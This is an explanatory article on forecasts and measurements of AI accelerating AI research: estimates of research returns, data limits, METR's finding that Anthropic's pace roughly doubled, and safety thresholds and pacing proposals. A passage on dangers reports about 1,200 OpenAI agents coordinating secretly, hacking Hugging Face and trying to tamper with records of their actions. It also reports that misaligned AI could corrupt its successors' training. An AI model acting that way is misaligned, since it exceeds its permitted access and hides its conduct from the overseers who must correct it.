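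Epoch AI's analysis gives reasons both to raise and to lower estimates of r. Its author thinks that training efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, while several estimates of r assume threefold. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, using the tenfold figure would multiply those estimates by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, if research effort grew at the rate they assume. But the gains from some algorithms depend on scale, which strengthens the suspicion that growth in compute has inflated estimates of r. The author is unsure of the net effect but leans against an explosion, putting the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 percent. In 2025 Davidson gave almost the same outcome a 10 to 40 percent chance, so the two forecasts overlap despite their different arguments.

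In September 2026, Davidson wrote that scale-dependent algorithms might make progress half as fast when training compute is constant, which would halve r and could plausibly prevent an explosion. By November, Davidson had concluded in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the effect is probably small, because companies are likely to compare each new model with a recent one rather than a decade-old baseline.

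An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

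Even in this example, the correction lowers the growth rate from ln 3.3 to ln 2.5, which reduces r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would stay well above the threshold, but one near Tadepalli's 1.07 would fall below it. The calculation also leaves out ideas that researchers discover only because they are working at a new scale, but researchers with constant compute would look for algorithms suited to the scale they had. Only the companies have the data to replace the invented numbers, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

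*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides a little of that data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. This counts against the view that software progress depends on ever-larger training runs, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic's runs grew from year to year and provides little information about experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a company could need only modest training runs and still lack enough chips to test its ideas.

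### Shortages of data

Better data may explain much of the progress that new algorithms don't. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Large models may gain less from carefully filtered data, and many design changes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. But if data are the main source of progress, fixed training compute may be less of an obstacle, since automated researchers could test new datasets by training models on them.

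Data could then run short instead. Davidson expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it (*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought, 2026). The quantity of data is the smallest problem, because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments and better software needs less of it. Quality is a bigger problem, because developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human expertise, and AI systems that surpass human experts would have to produce better examples themselves. New techniques would also lack the millions of human-written explanations and programs that today's models use to learn about existing ones. Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

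The argument holds only if the handicap is about the same at every step. If each step takes 50 percent longer than it otherwise would, each can still be shorter than the one before, and r doesn't change. If good data became harder to produce with every step, β would rise and r would fall. Past estimates of r may also be too high because counts of research staff leave out most of the effort that goes into data, on which developers spend billions of dollars, including on work by human experts.

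### Research or broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, later of the startup Mechanize, are sceptical for a broader reason. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. This claim doesn't depend on whether algorithms need large training runs. It could be true even if r were well above one, because better AI software has limited economic value until people use it outside AI companies. A severe shortage of compute for experiments could also prevent an explosion even if they were wrong and research were the most valuable use of AI.

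Forethought responds that an explosion in AI research would soon lead to broad automation. A model trained for one kind of work often does badly at another, but learning methods transfer much better. Developers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson therefore expects automated researchers to find methods that learn a new job from about as much experience as a person needs. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from in each one. Davidson expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion, but this would require learning methods that don't yet exist and companies willing to share their data.

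## Forecasts, measured speed-ups and the rules tied to them

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, combines estimates of r with two other uncertain quantities to forecast the size of an explosion. The simulation starts at full automation, defined as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments stays constant. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at one, so the fixed supply of compute slows research but does not cap its speed.

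| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Factors of ten before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to more parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mainly from surveys and a simple calculation. Five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Their average guess was 5, which implies about 10 for software alone. The standard model gives about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements by then.

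They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With the median values this factor is 0.97, so each doubling is only 3 percent shorter than the last. The simulation also lowers r steadily until it reaches zero at the limits of software. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below one a sixth of the way to those limits, after software has improved by slightly less than two of the eleven factors of ten.

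Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that software alone would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in ten years or more. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to match three years of AI progress. A sixfold initial speed-up that held steady for a year would be enough, and about 60 percent of the simulation's draws start with a speed-up above six. The three-year forecast therefore depends mostly on the initial jump and could come true if r is one. Fitting ten years into one requires software progress to average 20 times its recent pace, which usually requires further acceleration after the initial jump and software that is still far from its limits.

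The distance to those limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore reduce training compute by about four factors of ten, or two to six given the uncertainty. They add another four to ten for gains beyond human efficiency, because people see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on irrelevant material, and have brains limited by physical constraints.

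Most of these additions are guesses, and multiplying them risks counting the same gain twice. Davidson and Houlden lowered their upper figure from 14 to 10 for that reason. They also note that the largest gain Epoch AI has measured is an improvement of about a hundredfold over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. If software were only six factors of ten from its limits, r would fall from 1.2 to below one after the first tenfold gain.

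### The AI 2027 forecast

The takeoff forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, sets out four milestones: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and general superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without help from AI. They then shorten that time using a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster progress is with AI help than without it. The multipliers at the four milestones are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000.

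For example, the forecasters think humans would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. At a constant multiplier of 5, this would take almost ten months, and at 25 it would take less than two. If the multiplier rises by a constant percentage with each unit of progress, the time is

4 / (5 × ln 5) × (1 − 1/5) ≈ 0.4 years

or a little under five months.

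The forecast has no explicit r. It includes diminishing returns through the human-only times, which grow much longer at the later milestones, and feedback through the multipliers. This lets it consider particular abilities, such as research judgement, that an r model combines into a single number. But nobody has observed how long humans take to build a superhuman researcher, whereas there is historical data for estimating r. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median at about 20 percent.

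The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced this method in December 2025 with a single model of timelines and takeoff. The new model forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the old method did, mainly because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the new model to eight parameters and got 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032 (METR *Notes*, February 2026). Measurements later in 2026 gave reasons to doubt that the early speed-up would be as slow as the forecasters expected.

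### From slower developers to a doubled pace

In an early randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The LessWrong user habryka (2025) republished the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a reason not to rely on people's reports of their own productivity.

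By early 2026 the same kind of trial had become hard to run. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that some developers held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One described avoiding work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is.

METR then examined a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal records and about 15 interviews with staff. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores, training compute, headcounts and data on AI use, including results for unreleased models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not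 ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

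When METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models, whose research abilities are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

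METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old pace. The progress multiplier is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other causes besides AI helped start it in late 2025.

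A new method can raise the pace of progress for a time without a feedback loop, which is another reason for caution about causes. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capabilities, apparently because of reasoning models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as crediting the sudden improvement in its Mythos Preview model to human research done without significant help from AI.

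Outsiders cannot check METR's attribution. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety research. The public figures alone support a real acceleration, though with uncertainty, and the case that AI is the main cause depends largely on METR's judgement.

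### The companies' own figures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much research AI does. In September 2026 it proposed that AI companies report the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. They also quote OpenAI as saying that it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, including to train and evaluate future models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days.

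These shares measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa argues in METR's notes that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves. AI may also take over the easiest work first. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

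### Why a doubled pace isn't enough

A company can double its pace with AI's help and still need new staff and chips to keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better AI raises research output, which improves AI again. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Roughly, if the product is below one, each trip round the loop adds less than the one before, and the effect dies out.

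The standard model shows how a weak loop can still double the pace. In steady growth, software grows r times as fast as effective research labour. Suppose hiring adds h percent a year to that labour, and each 1 percent improvement in software adds another s percent. If software grows by a percent a year, then

a = r(h + s·a), and so a = r·h / (1 − r·s)

Without AI help, software would grow at a rate of r·h. If, for example, r = 1.2 and s = 0.4, the strength of the loop is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, and software grows 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.9, times as fast as it would without AI. But if hiring stopped, h would be zero and progress would gradually fade. Growth in compute for experiments can support progress as hiring does. Acceleration sustains itself only when r·s exceeds one. Under full automation s equals one, which gives the familiar condition that r must exceed one.

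Anthropic's staff and compute were both growing while METR measured the company's pace, so the doubling is compatible with a loop well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, writing before METR's results, roughly estimated that existing loops were still below it. They also allow that AI may improve more at AI research benchmarks than at other valuable work. Because METR's index covers well-specified tasks, much of the measured acceleration could be of this narrow kind.

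### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, draws the more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI has multiplied research labour by about ten. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so Cotra attributes the whole acceleration to software, whose progress must have more than doubled, to perhaps two to three times its old pace. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied research labour by about four to nine. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because easy improvements also run out faster at the higher pace.

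Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, close to this estimate, but the 2025 trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is about 0.7, the figure from American manufacturing, and the two have equal weights, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 26 times the labour instead of nine.

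Cotra extrapolates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this naive. The extrapolation assumes that better AI will keep speeding up researchers by more and more, and that this will outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A single doubling is little evidence for that. In Epoch AI's analysis, a pair of straight lines best fitted the three accelerating measures, which suggests a single change of pace rather than a continuously steepening curve. However, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

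The measurements still surprised some forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and it puts the measured pace several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The faster pace is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines more seriously, even though the doubling doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

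### What faster progress would endanger

Rapid acceleration would leave less time to make AI safe and to adapt to it. Chan and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where threats spread digitally or by themselves but defences need physical work. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people must still manufacture and administer vaccines, while viruses copy themselves. AI could also accelerate safety research, so the outcome depends partly on how much AI labour companies assign to it.

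Automation would also weaken human oversight, because people who no longer do the research may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from their developers', could then corrupt the training of their successors. Chan and colleagues cite the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of AI agents acting outside their intended limits. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, hacked the platform and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

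The third danger is concentrated power. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Within a country, leaders who could automate government and military work would need the cooperation of fewer people. These dangers grow with the speed of progress, whether or not the acceleration is strictly self-sustaining. Ten years of progress in one year would be about as dangerous even if the acceleration then stopped.

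### Anthropic's twofold threshold

According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold that is met when two conditions hold. The first is that capabilities progress, or the company expects them to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

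Whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold is disputed. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

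Much of the dispute is about the baseline. METR compares the present pace with an average over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, which could be higher. It also matters how much of the speed-up is attributed to AI, since a total speed-up of two with a progress multiplier of 1.7 meets a loose reading of the policy but not a strict one. Because the estimates are so uncertain, a company that waits for clear proof of a factor of two will probably act late. Anthropic's earlier assessments give further reason for outside checks. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the company's February case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

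### Reporting and pacing

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to send standard reports to public authorities and independent auditors. The reports could cover the share of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of algorithmic progress, and incidents involving internal AI systems. Companies could also disclose how they divide research spending among human staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of r and show whether compute is becoming a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues also argue that governments should develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion before it starts, because it would outpace ordinary policymaking.

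One of their co-authors, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace themselves by adopting common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argues that the limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose gains pretraining loss does not measure. This gap is serious because automated researchers could keep improving a model after pretraining without bringing it closer to the limit.

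Anthropic is also trying a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait would make a three-month generation about 15 percent longer and a one-month generation almost 50 percent longer, so a fixed delay slows progress most when the loop is fastest. It also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. But the delay applies only to Anthropic, and researchers could still speed up their work with better scaffolding for models they already use.
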